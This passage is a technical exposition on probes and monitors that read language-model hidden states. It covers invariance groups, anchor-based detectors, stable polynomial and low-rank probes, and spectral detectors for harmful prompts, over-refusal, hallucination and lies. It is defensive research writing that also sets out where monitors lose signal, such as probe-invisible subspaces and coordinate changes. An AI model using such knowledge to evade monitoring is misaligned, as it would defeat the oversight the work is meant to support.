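Under O(d), invariant polynomials can approximate every continuous invariant score, and averaging shows why. Let f be such a score, and consider hidden states and anchors whose lengths are at most some fixed number. The proof has four steps:

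1. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some ordinary polynomial p differs from f by at most ε everywhere on this set.
2. Average p over all rotations and reflections, applying each one to the hidden state and the anchors together. Call the result p̄. This average exists because O(d) is compact and so has a uniform probability distribution.
3. The average is invariant. It is also a polynomial, because a linear change of coordinates never raises the degree of p.
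4. Since f is the same at every point of an orbit, the difference between f and p̄ is the average of the differences between f and p along the orbit. Each of these is at most ε, so their average is too.

By Weyl's theorem, p̄ is a polynomial in the inner products. Averaging x² + xy + x over the smaller group of quarter turns gives (x² + y²)/2, because the xy and x terms cancel.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that averaging any predictor in this way gives the closest invariant predictor in mean square, provided that the input distribution is invariant. That predictor may still be useless; for example, averaging a linear probe w·h over all rotations of h gives zero for every input.

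The approximation theorem also does not guarantee that a simple classifier is enough. Blum-Smith and colleagues describe three kinds of permutation-invariant network that distinguish the same orbits but can approximate different sets of functions. The most restricted kind computes φ(x) + φ(y) for two neurons x and y, where φ can be any continuous function. It cannot approximate the product xy. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but for the product these sums are 1 and 0.

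One can also train an ordinary network on a single representative of each orbit. Aslan and colleagues prove that for permutation groups this method can approximate every continuous invariant function, although the representative can jump when the input changes slightly. For example, with cyclic shifts, one can choose the version that starts with the smallest entry. Then (1, 1.01, 5) stays the same, but the nearby point (1.01, 1, 5) becomes (1, 5, 1.01).

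### Instability under general invertible maps

The averaging argument fails for GL(d) because the group contains arbitrarily large stretches and has no uniform probability distribution. Every orbit comes arbitrarily close to the origin, so any invariant function that is continuous there has the same value on every orbit, whether or not it is a polynomial.

The coefficients of h in terms of the anchors can tell orbits apart, but they are unstable when the anchors are nearly parallel. For example, take h = (1, 1), a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 0.01). Then

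h = −99a₁ + 100a₂

If a rounding error changes a₂ to (1, 0.011), the coefficients become about −89.9 and 90.9, while the inner product h·a₂ changes by only 0.001. A detector that is invariant under all of GL(d) may therefore need much more precise measurements than one that is invariant only under rotations.

### What is missing with too few anchors

Anchors reduce the ambiguity because they rotate together with the hidden state. Suppose there are m linearly independent anchors, and put them in the columns of a matrix A. The monitor computes the inner products c = Aᵀh and K = AᵀA. From these we can recover the part of h that lies in the space spanned by the anchors:

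p = AK⁻¹c

With d independent anchors, p equals h. The coefficients K⁻¹c describe h relative to the anchors and stay the same under any rotation, so an invariant detector can express any function of the hidden state within one model. It still cannot detect, regardless of where the anchors are, that a particular coordinate is large, but that property can differ between two equivalent copies of the model.

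With fewer anchors, some of h is missing. Let r = h − p be the part perpendicular to all the anchors. We can calculate its length from

‖r‖² = ‖h‖² − cᵀK⁻¹c

but we cannot determine its direction. Lee and Kondor use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions on which every probe in a given set is zero. If we treat each inner product with an anchor as a linear probe, this subspace contains everything perpendicular to the anchors and has d − m dimensions.

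In three dimensions, the hidden states (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, −2) both have a squared length of 6 and an inner product of 1 with each of the anchors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Reflecting the third axis swaps the two states and leaves the anchors in place, so no rotation- and reflection-invariant function of these vectors can distinguish the states. If a positive third coordinate marks harm, the detector cannot tell which state is harmful. Adding a third anchor at (0, 0, 1) solves the problem without giving up invariance, because its inner products with the two states are 2 and −2.

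Two texts rarely have exactly the same inner products with 100 anchors, so in practice the loss usually appears as greater overlap between the classes. The choice of anchors can matter much more than their number. Suppose harmful and harmless states are Gaussian and vary equally in all 4,096 directions, and their averages are four standard deviations apart, on opposite sides of zero. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of about 0.998. If 100 anchors point in random directions, their span typically contains only 100/4,096 of the squared distance between the averages. Within that span, the averages are about 0.63 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC falls to about 0.67. If two of the anchors are the class averages, the span contains the whole difference and the AUROC stays at 0.998.

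A monitor that uses only angles also discards length. The states (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 4) make the same angle with every anchor. This loses no information after RMSNorm. Before RMSNorm, a monitor can keep length information and still be basis-independent by using the ratio of a state's length to an anchor's.

### Symmetric copies that never occur

An invariant detector can also fail because it is too simple, even when every orbit contains only one label. Wang and colleagues show this using the same reflection of the third axis. Suppose the harmful states are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the harmless ones are (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). An ordinary linear probe can separate them by the third coordinate. A linear probe that is invariant under the reflection must ignore that coordinate, and no such probe classifies more than three of the four states correctly. The product of the first two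 coordinates is also invariant and separates the harmful states from the harmless ones perfectly, so invariance does not make the task impossible.

In this example, the reflected copies of the four states never occur in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls such a symmetry extrinsic and suggests that imposing it may even help. Wang and colleagues found a case where imposing it hurt performance. A robot had to push one object to the left and another to the right, and the two sides of its workspace were different shades of grey. A network with left–right symmetry built in had to learn which shades marked which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, while an ordinary network succeeded in 99.5%.

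### How much data the right symmetry saves

The main benefit of restricting a detector is that it has less to learn. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate this benefit exactly for least-squares regression. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and that the true linear predictor is invariant. If there are n examples and n > d + 1, averaging the fitted predictor over the group reduces its expected squared error by

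σ²k / (n − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and k is the number of dimensions of weights that averaging removes. For a reflection of one coordinate, k is 1. For all permutations of the coordinates, k is d − 1, because the only invariant linear predictors give every coordinate the same weight.

A linear predictor is invariant under the rotations and reflections that leave every anchor in place exactly when its weights are a weighted sum of the anchors. With d coordinates and m linearly independent anchors, invariance therefore removes k = d − m dimensions from the space of possible weights. For 4,096 coordinates, 100 anchors and 8,193 examples, ordinary least squares has an expected error of σ² beyond the unavoidable noise. Averaging the fitted predictor over these rotations and reflections reduces this to about 0.02σ².

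Elesedy and Zaidi give a different formula for when there are fewer examples than coordinates, which is common for probes. For 1,000 examples, the saving is about 0.32σ² plus 0.18 times the variance of the true score. Invariance therefore helps even if the labels contain no noise.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the analysis to a large class of smooth nonlinear functions. A finite group with |G| members has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. A continuous group can also reduce the number of dimensions in which the method has to learn. In their theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to

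(1/n)^(s/(s + D/2))

where s measures how smooth the function is and D is the number of dimensions left after treating each orbit as a single point. If s = 6 and the group reduces D from 10 to 2, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 15 times as many examples instead of 68 times.

For normalized hidden states with 4,096 coordinates and 100 fixed anchors, D falls from 4,095 to 100. The exact rates are of little use at this width. The theorem requires s to be greater than D/2, so the comparison without invariance would need a function with more than 2,000 derivatives. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) also shows that the saving approaches the full factor of |G|, the size of the group, only as the number of examples grows.

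In practice, an invariant classifier can still need far fewer training examples. Karim and Chlon trained classifiers to predict a property of eight numbers that did not depend on their order. An invariant classifier reached 97.9% accuracy with 1,000 examples. An ordinary one reached 85.8% with 1,000 and 96.8% with 100,000.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

All these savings assume that the true answer is invariant. Suppose instead that the true weights include a part perpendicular to the anchors, which contributes a variance of v to the score. The invariant predictor has to leave this part out. Repeating the least-squares calculation gives a net saving of

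σ²(d − m)/(n − d − 1) − v

The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but v stays the same. If v = 0.2σ², using the 100 anchors reduces the error by about 0.78σ² with 8,193 examples and increases it by about 0.10σ² with 45,057. (This calculation is for predicting a number, so it does not directly give a monitor's AUROC.)

Karim and Chlon observed a similar reversal in their robot experiments. Their model had to pick the correct future scene from 384 candidates, and they penalized it for giving different answers to the two versions of a command. A strong penalty improved the rank of the correct scene by 6.59 places with 150 training examples, but worsened it by 0.38 places with 1,200. The second effect is small, and they used only three random seeds, but the calculation predicts this change of direction.

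Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, study how much symmetry to impose. They let λ be the fraction of the group's transformations that a model must respect. For exact invariance under those transformations, the part of their error bound that depends on λ is, with enough data,

C²λ^(2/q) + C₁/√(nλ)

where q measures the dimension of the group, and C and C₁ are constants. The first term is the cost of imposing more symmetry and the second is the error from having limited data. Setting q = 1 and both constants to 0.04, the bound is lowest at λ ≈ 0.33 for 10,000 examples and at λ ≈ 0.13 for a million. More data therefore favours imposing less symmetry.

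These values only illustrate the trade-off. C depends on how quickly the correct answer can change with the input, not on how much it actually changes along an orbit, so the bound includes a penalty for imposing symmetry even when the symmetry is exact. Wang and colleagues' bounds are more informative here because they measure how much the labels vary within each orbit, but a developer needs to know the input distribution to calculate them.

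Petrache and Trivedi also allow a model to be nearly invariant, meaning a transformation can change its loss by up to ε. This gives the model more freedom to fit an imperfect symmetry, but adds 2ε to the bound on how much worse it may do on new data. If a monitor is only nearly invariant, a change of coordinates can also move a score across the alarm threshold.

### A model whose axes are not all alike

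Training favours some axes of the residual stream, so a real model's hidden states are not spread evenly over their orbits, which breaks an assumption behind Elesedy and Zaidi's result. Suppose two coordinates x and y are always equal, and the correct score is x. The least-squares fit with the smallest weights is (x + y)/2, which is exactly right on this data. Reflecting y does not change the correct score, but averaging the fit over this reflection gives x/2, which is wrong whenever x is nonzero. Averaging makes the fit less accurate here because the reflected states (x, −x) never occur in the data.

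Large differences in scale between axes can also hide a weak signal. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to harm, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and is 4 higher for harmful inputs. The inner product with the anchor (100, 1) is 100h₁ + h₂. Its standard deviation is about 10,000, so a difference of 4 is almost undetectable. With a second anchor, (100, −1), the monitor can recover h₂ by subtracting the second inner product from the first and halving the result, but only if it keeps enough precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10,000 are 64 apart, so rounding the inner products before subtracting them would destroy the signal.

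If a monitor will only ever run on one fixed set of weights, accepting these limits gives it no protection it needs, although invariance may still reduce the training data required. If it must work under only some changes of coordinates, we can require invariance under just those changes. The orbits are then smaller, and the detector can express more labels. For example, a detector that only has to work under rotations that leave coordinate 17 unchanged can use that coordinate directly.

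This is equivalent to treating the axis of coordinate 17 as another anchor. In a separately trained model, the operator may not know whether any direction plays the same role. An anchor from a reference text is easier to replace, because the operator can run the same text through the new model.

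## Polynomial probes that survive any affine change of coordinates

A monitor does not have to be invariant if its developers can rewrite or refit it after each change of coordinates. They then need only a stable family of probes, meaning one that always contains a replacement that gives every input the same score as before. Linear probes are stable under Aff(d), the group of invertible linear maps combined with shifts. Lee and Kondor chose this group because a final readout with biases can compensate for any such change. They also worked out which other finite-dimensional linear spaces of probes are stable.

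A linear space of scores is closed under addition and under multiplication by constants. It is finite-dimensional if every score in it is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. In two coordinates, for example, the linear probes are the weighted sums of 1, x and y. Finite dimension keeps the probe simple. The space of all continuous functions is also stable, but a probe that can compute any of them may compute something that the model never did.

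The theorem is as follows. Let V be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions of d coordinates that is stable under Aff(d). Then either V contains only the zero function, or V consists of exactly the polynomials of degree at most ℓ, for some whole number ℓ.

Degree 0 gives the constants, degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds all the squares and products of coordinates. Nothing lies in between. Suppose that V contains the single product xy. Stability then forces in five more functions:

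- shifting x by 1 gives (x + 1)y, and subtracting xy leaves y;
- shifting y by 1 leaves x in the same way;
- shifting x by 1 in the function x, and subtracting x, leaves 1;
- replacing x with x + y gives xy + y², so V contains y²;
- replacing y with x + y gives x² + xy, so V contains x².

A developer who adds one product to a linear probe therefore has to allow every square and every other product as well.

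### Why only polynomials remain

The proof has five steps.

1. V contains the derivatives of its members. If f is in V, so is (f(x + t) − f(x))/t for every nonzero t, because V is stable under shifts. A finite-dimensional space also contains the limits of its members, so it contains the derivative. (Since f need not have a derivative to begin with, Lee and Kondor first average f over small shifts. The averages are smooth, lie in V and come arbitrarily close to f, which is possible only if f is smooth too.)
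2. Every member is built from polynomials and exponentials. With one coordinate and a space of dimension m, the function f and its first m derivatives are m + 1 members of V, so some weighted sum of them is zero. This is a linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and its solutions are sums of terms p(x)e^(μx), where p is a polynomial and μ may be a complex number. With several coordinates, a similar argument uses all the partial derivatives together.
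3. Stretching removes the exponentials. Replacing x with tx turns e^(μx) into e^(tμx). If μ is not zero, different values of t give infinitely many linearly independent functions, which cannot all fit in V. So μ is zero, and only polynomials are left.
4. V contains the parts of each degree separately. Let f_k collect the terms of f that have degree k. Then f(th) = f₀ + tf₁ + t²f₂ + …, and combining this equation for several values of t isolates each part.
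5. The highest degree brings in everything below it. As with xy, linear changes of coordinates turn one nonzero polynomial of degree ℓ into all the others of that degree, and derivatives supply the lower degrees.

If the group contained only shifts, the multiples of eˣ would also form a stable space, because e^(x+t) = eᵗeˣ.

### Labels that need degree 2

Let a and b be two features that each equal 1 or −1, and let the label be true when they agree. This is the XOR problem, up to swapping true and false. The values of a linear score w₁a + w₂b + c on the agreeing inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its values on the differing inputs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The score therefore cannot be above a threshold on both agreeing inputs and below it on both differing inputs. The product ab separates the two cases, since it equals 1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ.

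Lee and Kondor embedded a and b in 64 coordinates with a random affine map, then fitted a linear probe and a full quadratic probe. The linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and the quadratic probe had 1.000. Another affine change of coordinates would not have helped the linear probe, because stability implies that if a linear probe solved the problem in the new coordinates, one would also solve it in the old ones.

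The figure of 0.501 slightly understates how well linear probes can do. A linear score can flag (1, 1) alone, which classifies three of the four inputs correctly and gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Logistic regression misses this solution because, on balanced data, its loss is lowest when both weights are zero. However, if the four inputs are equally common, every linear score ranks them no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

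Other labelings need polynomials of higher degree. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points evenly around a circle and gave them alternating labels. For N = 2, this is XOR again. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while polynomials of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on new points.

Lee and Kondor found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of small open language models made for research. They gave the models sentences of the form "A is true. B is false. C is true." Linear probes recovered the truth of each letter perfectly, and Lee and Kondor then fitted polynomials to the three probe scores. Conjunctions such as "A and B" needed only degree 1, XOR needed degree 2, and the parity of all three letters needed degree 3, at all six layers tested in each of two models. Because the letter probes were perfect, the result mostly reflects the arithmetic of true and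 false and establishes little about how language models combine facts.

### Products of linear scores

A full quadratic probe on a hidden state of width d has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients for squares and products, d linear weights and a constant. With d = 4,096, that makes 8,394,753 coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. A full cubic probe has about 11.5 billion coefficients, more than the total number of parameters in Mistral 7B, whose hidden states have this width.

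Full quadratic probes are slow to fit even on small models. Lee and Kondor fitted probes to detect whether a word is singular or plural in the smallest Pythia model, which has 512 coordinates. The full quadratic took 44 minutes to fit and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.917, while a linear probe took 38 seconds and reached 0.919. At 768 coordinates, the quadratic fit did not finish within their computing budget.

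Their solution is to build the quadratic part from a few products of linear scores. With one product, the probe is

f(h) = α(u·h + p)(v·h + q) + w·h + b

This is a rank-1 probe, and a rank-R probe has R such products. At d = 4,096, a rank-1 probe has 12,292 parameters. Rank 1 is enough for the XOR label because ab is a product of two linear scores.

A change of coordinates h′ = Ah + t turns each linear score into another linear score, as it does for an ordinary linear probe. A product of two linear scores therefore remains a product of two linear scores, and the rank does not grow. But a probe with few monomials (single squares or products of coordinates) can end up with many. For example, replacing x with x + y turns the single monomial x² into the three monomials of x² + 2xy + y².

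This explains why the 50-term quadratic in Lee and Kondor's test fell to an R² of −18.3. The test was harsh, since they refitted nothing. If they had rewritten the old probe in full in the new coordinates, it would have given the same scores but needed far more than 50 terms. A change of coordinates therefore removes the sparsity that was the reason for using such a probe.

In a separate test, Lee and Kondor took 29 coordinates from the smallest Pythia model, applied 20 random affine maps to them and retrained each kind of probe for each map. The standard deviation of the AUROC across coordinate systems was 0.0011 for rank-1 probes, 0.0040 for full quadratics and 0.188 for a small neural network with a similar number of parameters. The results for full quadratics varied slightly even though they form a stable family. A likely reason is that the fit penalises large weights, and general affine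 maps do not preserve this penalty.

Low-rank probes are harder to fit than linear ones because the loss can have many local minima. Lee and Kondor usually start a fit from 30 to 50 random points and keep the best result, but they used only two or three on a synthetic task where the right answer was exactly one product. The rank-1 probe reached an R² of 0.984 on that task and the full quadratic reached 1.000, so the search can miss a solution that a rank-1 probe is able to represent.

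### Subject–verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement is a natural XOR, because both words must be singular or both plural. Lee and Kondor tested this on real hidden states, using a corpus of English sentences with grammatical labels. They trained 30 linear probes on single words, for properties such as part of speech, number and tense. They applied these probes to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores, and used a second classifier, the head, to predict agreement from them. A quadratic head on linear scores is still a quadratic function of the hidden states, so the theorem applies to it.

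| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | Rank-1 head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The numbers are AUROCs on test data. The rank-1 head beat the linear head by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beat the full quadratic head, which contains every rank-1 head as a special case. The full quadratic head had to fit coefficients for 1,830 squares and products on 4,000 training pairs, and it overfitted, with a training AUROC of at least 0.995 on every model.

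The linear head scored much higher than the 0.5 expected on a balanced XOR, probably because the four combinations of singular and plural were not equally common. If most matching pairs are singular, a linear head can rank most of the matches at the top by counting the singular words in each pair.

Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of every pair, in both classes, from different sentences so that the head could not succeed by detecting whether two words came from the same sentence. As a result, the experiment does not test whether the model detects a grammatical error, because the model never processed the two words together. The head only compared two features that linear probes had already extracted.

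In a related test on the largest of the three models, a quadratic head that used only the scores for grammatical number had a balanced accuracy of 0.863. A linear head reached 0.705, and a fixed rule that applied thresholds to the probe scores reached 0.805. The fixed rule therefore achieved part of the quadratic head's advantage over the linear head without fitting a polynomial. Another baseline, which multiplied matching coordinates of the raw hidden states, reached 0.730. This is a weak comparison for low-rank probes because these products depend on the choice of axes.

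Degree 2 helps much less with conjunctions. For labels such as "a plural noun that is the object of a verb", a linear head already had an AUROC of 0.956 to 0.993. Quadratic heads added at most 2 points and cubic heads at most another 0.1.

### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A safety monitor has to compute an XOR if it must use one score to catch both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. In both cases, whether the model refuses does not match whether the request is harmful.

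Lee and Kondor gave Qwen2.5 7B 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They ran each prompt under two sets of instructions, one requiring strict safety and one asking only for helpfulness, which produced 2,000 records. One linear probe estimated risk from the hidden states of the prompt, and another estimated refusal from the hidden states of the response. Using these two scores, a rank-1 head detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.974 for a full quadratic head and 0.906 for a linear head.

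The gain is real but much smaller than the gain for agreement. Some of the four combinations of risk and refusal were probably rare in these data, because a linear head could hardly reach 0.906 if all four were equally common.

An operator can also avoid the XOR by using two linear alarms, one for harmful compliance and one for over-refusal. Each mistake is a conjunction (harmful compliance, for example, means that the prompt is risky and the model has not refused), and a linear head can represent a conjunction of two clear-cut features. Separate alarms would also show the operator which mistake had occurred. A quadratic head is useful mainly when a single score has to cover both.

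### Polynomial monitors for harmful prompts

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built polynomial monitors for a different reason, which was to spend more computation on difficult inputs. Oldfield and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their monitor averages the residual-stream states of all tokens in a prompt into one vector z and computes

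score = b + w·z + Σ λ_r (u_r·z)² + Σ λ′_r (u′_r·z)³ + …

up to degree 5, with 64 directions for each degree above 1. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 coordinates, this takes about 1.4 million parameters. A full polynomial of degree 5 would take nearly 40 quadrillion.

The developers train the polynomial one degree at a time. They fit an ordinary linear probe, freeze it, fit the squared terms, freeze those, and so on. They can then cut off the sum after any degree and still have a working monitor. In a cascade, the monitor stops as soon as the partial score is clearly high or low. With suitable thresholds, the cascade on Gemma often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

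The main dataset was WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to fool safety systems. It has about 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The table gives F1 scores on the test set as percentages. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor catches. The neural probe has one hidden layer and about as many parameters as the polynomial. The low-rank quadratic has no terms above degree 2.

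| Model | Linear | Low-rank quadratic | Neural probe | Degree-5 polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B base | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. A linear probe can evidently detect most harmful prompts in this dataset. The gain was larger in some categories. On Gemma, it was almost 10 points of accuracy for requests about private individuals and for social stereotypes.

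Results on other datasets favour the polynomial more clearly. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. On Gemma, the polynomial wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe. It also caught slightly more of the toxic ones (82.2% against 78.7%). Still, only 44% of the prompts it flagged were labelled toxic, which Oldfield and colleagues attribute mainly to different standards for what counts as harmful.

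They also found that a single direction per degree often failed to improve on the linear probe, whereas a single product was the best choice in the agreement test. The two meanings of rank differ slightly. Oldfield and colleagues add up powers of single directions, and a product of two different linear scores takes two squares:

(u·z)(v·z) = ¼((u + v)·z)² − ¼((u − v)·z)²

This probably isn't the whole explanation, because agreement depends on one relation between two features, while harmful prompts come in many kinds and may need many directions.

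This family of monitors is stable under GL(d), because an invertible linear map turns each power of a linear score into another such power, and the average over tokens transforms in the same way as each hidden state. The family is not stable under shifts, because the formula has no constant inside the brackets. After a shift, (u·z)⁵ becomes (u·z − c)⁵, which expands into lower powers along the same direction. This adds the 64 directions of the fifth-degree term to the lower degrees, which allow only 64 directions each. Including a constant inside each bracket, as in Lee and Kondor's products, would make the family stable under Aff(d).

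Oldfield and colleagues value the polynomial partly because it can attribute a decision to pairs of neurons (coordinates of the hidden state). For a prompt that asked how to make a nuclear bomb, the terms up to degree 2 gave a score of 18.11, and the interaction of coordinates 4830 and 2483 contributed 0.005 of it. If we rotate the residual stream and rewrite the monitor to match, the score is still 18.11, but that pair's contribution changes. The attribution can be accurate for one set of weights, but it need not hold for equivalent models.

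### How far the uniqueness goes

Lee and Kondor describe the polynomials as the unique hierarchy of simple, stable probes. This uniqueness depends heavily on requiring each family to be a linear space, and their own low-rank probes don't meet that requirement. For example, the products h₁h₂ and h₃h₄ both have rank 1, but their sum has rank 2. The smallest linear space that contains every rank-1 quadratic probe is the space of all quadratics, which has 8.4 million dimensions. Without the linear-space requirement, many non-polynomial families qualify too.

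Small neural networks are an important example. Consider a probe with K neurons,

f(h) = b + Σ c_k σ(u_k·h + p_k)

where σ is any fixed function. After an affine change of coordinates, we can rewrite each u_k and p_k in the same way as the weights and constant of a linear probe. Every neuron then receives the same number as before, so every input keeps its score. The family is stable under Aff(d) for any σ and any K. Adding more layers makes no difference, because they receive only the outputs of the first. The first-layer weights do have to be free: a network that may read only a few coordinates is as fragile as a sparse polynomial.

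Two neurons are enough for XOR. With ReLU as σ,

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) = |a + b|

which is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ. At d = 4,096 a two-neuron probe has 8,197 parameters, fewer than a rank-1 quadratic.

A linear space still has advantages. With the usual losses, fitting the weights is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The average of two monitors' scores also stays in the family. And the dimension limits what the probe can memorize, since a space of dimension m cannot produce every possible labelling of more than m examples. Having few parameters does not guarantee such a limit. For example, the family sin(w·h + p) is stable and has only d + 1 parameters, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which it can fit any labelling if the weights are large enough.

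These reasons do not single out polynomials in practice. ReLU networks of fixed size also have limited capacity, and low-rank polynomials lose both convexity and closure under addition. In Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, the polynomial beat the neural probe of similar size by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. The neural network in Lee and Kondor's refitting test was very sensitive to the choice of coordinates, but this was probably because of its training, since an affine change of coordinates keeps a network in the same family if its first layer is unrestricted. Symmetry rules out sparse monomials but gives no reason to prefer polynomials to small neural networks, or the reverse.

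The theorem also depends on the group, and it fails for O(d) alone. Rotations and reflections leave ‖h‖ unchanged, so its multiples form a stable one-dimensional space of continuous functions, but ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²) is not a polynomial when d is at least 2. Step 1 of the proof does not apply because O(d) contains no shifts. The residual stream of a model with RMSNorm also allows one common change of scale, but this only multiplies ‖h‖ by a constant, so the space remains stable. Aff(d) excludes ‖h‖ because shifts turn it into the distances from infinitely many different points. These functions are linearly independent, so no finite-dimensional space contains them all.

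If the group consists of rotations, reflections and shifts, only polynomials are possible again, because rotating a nonzero exponent μ produces infinitely many others. But there are now stable spaces between degree 1 and degree 2. One consists of the weighted sums of 1, the d coordinates and ‖h‖². It is stable under shifts because

‖h + t‖² = ‖h‖² + 2t·h + ‖t‖²

At d = 4,096 this space has 4,098 dimensions, one more than the space of linear probes. It contains the squared distance from h to any fixed point, so a probe from it can flag everything inside a sphere or everything outside one, which no linear probe can do.

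## Detectors built on angles, distances and spectra

Developers can avoid refitting a monitor by giving it only numbers that stay the same when the coordinates change, such as angles between hidden states. The monitor can then use any kind of classifier. Some of these numbers are computed from the monitored text alone, and researchers have tested them mostly on hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported. Others compare the text with anchors, and researchers have also tested these on harmful answers and deliberate lies.

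### Attention weights

An attention head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1 for each token. Output-preserving changes of coordinates do not affect the scores, so the weights are invariant too.

Let a_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j, and let A be the matrix of these weights. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so A has zeros above its diagonal, and its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries. AttentionScore, a detector from 2024, takes the logarithm of the determinant:

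log det A = Σ log a_ii

It therefore depends only on how much attention each token pays to itself.

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats the tokens as points in a network and uses the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a standard matrix in graph theory. This matrix has zeros above its diagonal too, so, as *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the eigenvalues are

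l_ii = s_i − a_ii

where s_i is the sink score, the average attention that token i receives from itself and later tokens. For example, suppose three tokens have the weights (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The first token's sink score is (1 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.77, so its eigenvalue is about −0.23. The other two are −0.15 and 0. Despite its name, this spectral feature only measures how much attention tokens receive from others compared with what they pay to themselves.

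In three models, the Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between hallucinated and correct answers in a larger share of attention heads than the log-determinant did. But the test counted each head's ten largest eigenvalues as ten separate examples and its log-determinant as one, which makes it easier for the eigenvalues to reach significance.

The detector joins the k largest eigenvalues from every head into one list, as *MMD-Flagger* (2025) describes. With 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and k = 10, the list has 10,240 numbers. The list still depends on an arbitrary choice, the order of the heads within a layer. A classifier that relies on head 5 would fail on an equivalent copy of the model that stored that head as number 9.

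### The spread of hidden states

*INSIDE* (2024) introduced EigenScore, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question K times, and the detector takes one hidden state z_i from each answer. If the model knows the answer, these states should lie close together. With z̄ for their average, the detector computes

C_ij = (z_i − z̄)·(z_j − z̄)

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (1/K) Σ log(λ_i + α)

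where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of C, and α is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A high score means that the answers are spread out, which is a sign of hallucination.

C contains only inner products of differences, so rotations, reflections and shifts leave the score unchanged. Scaling does change it. Doubling every hidden state quadruples the eigenvalues, which raises all scores by nearly the same amount. This preserves the ranking of inputs, but a fixed threshold no longer works. Invariance also depends on how the program centres the data. Subtracting the average state across answers commutes with every rotation, but subtracting from each state the average of its own coordinates, as LayerNorm does, commutes with only some.

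EigenScore is expensive, since the model has to answer every question several times. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, apply a similar idea to a single text. They put the hidden states of its T tokens into the columns of a matrix H and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, whose squares are the eigenvalues of HᵀH, the table of inner products between tokens. The D-Score is

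D = the number of σ_i that are at least σ₁/τ

for some fixed τ above 1. If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and τ = 4, the cutoff is 2.5 and D is 3. Rotating the states or multiplying them all by the same number leaves D unchanged, so it respects every change of coordinates that the residual stream of an RMSNorm model is known to allow. The hypothesis behind it is that a false claim makes the model represent both the claim and some evidence against it, which spreads the hidden states over more directions.

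Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, uses a related measure to detect lies. Residual rank is the share of the singular values that lies beyond the first eight:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

averaged over layers. Nyoma asked three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters factual questions, and also told them to give false answers as part of a story. For all 92 facts that a model both knew and lied about, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer.

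Both measures tend to grow with the length of the text, and instructions to lie take more words than a plain question. Nyoma therefore padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens on the smallest model. The average for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies, and the lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs. This control equalizes length but probably not variety, because copies of one token have similar hidden states and add few new directions, while a story prompt adds many different words. An operator would also rarely have an honest answer to the same question for comparison.

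### Angles from layer to layer

All layers of the residual stream share one rotation, so angles between the states of different layers are invariant too. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) follows a sentence's hidden state from the input h₀ to the last layer h_L. It averages how far the state moves and turns at each layer, relative to the total change:

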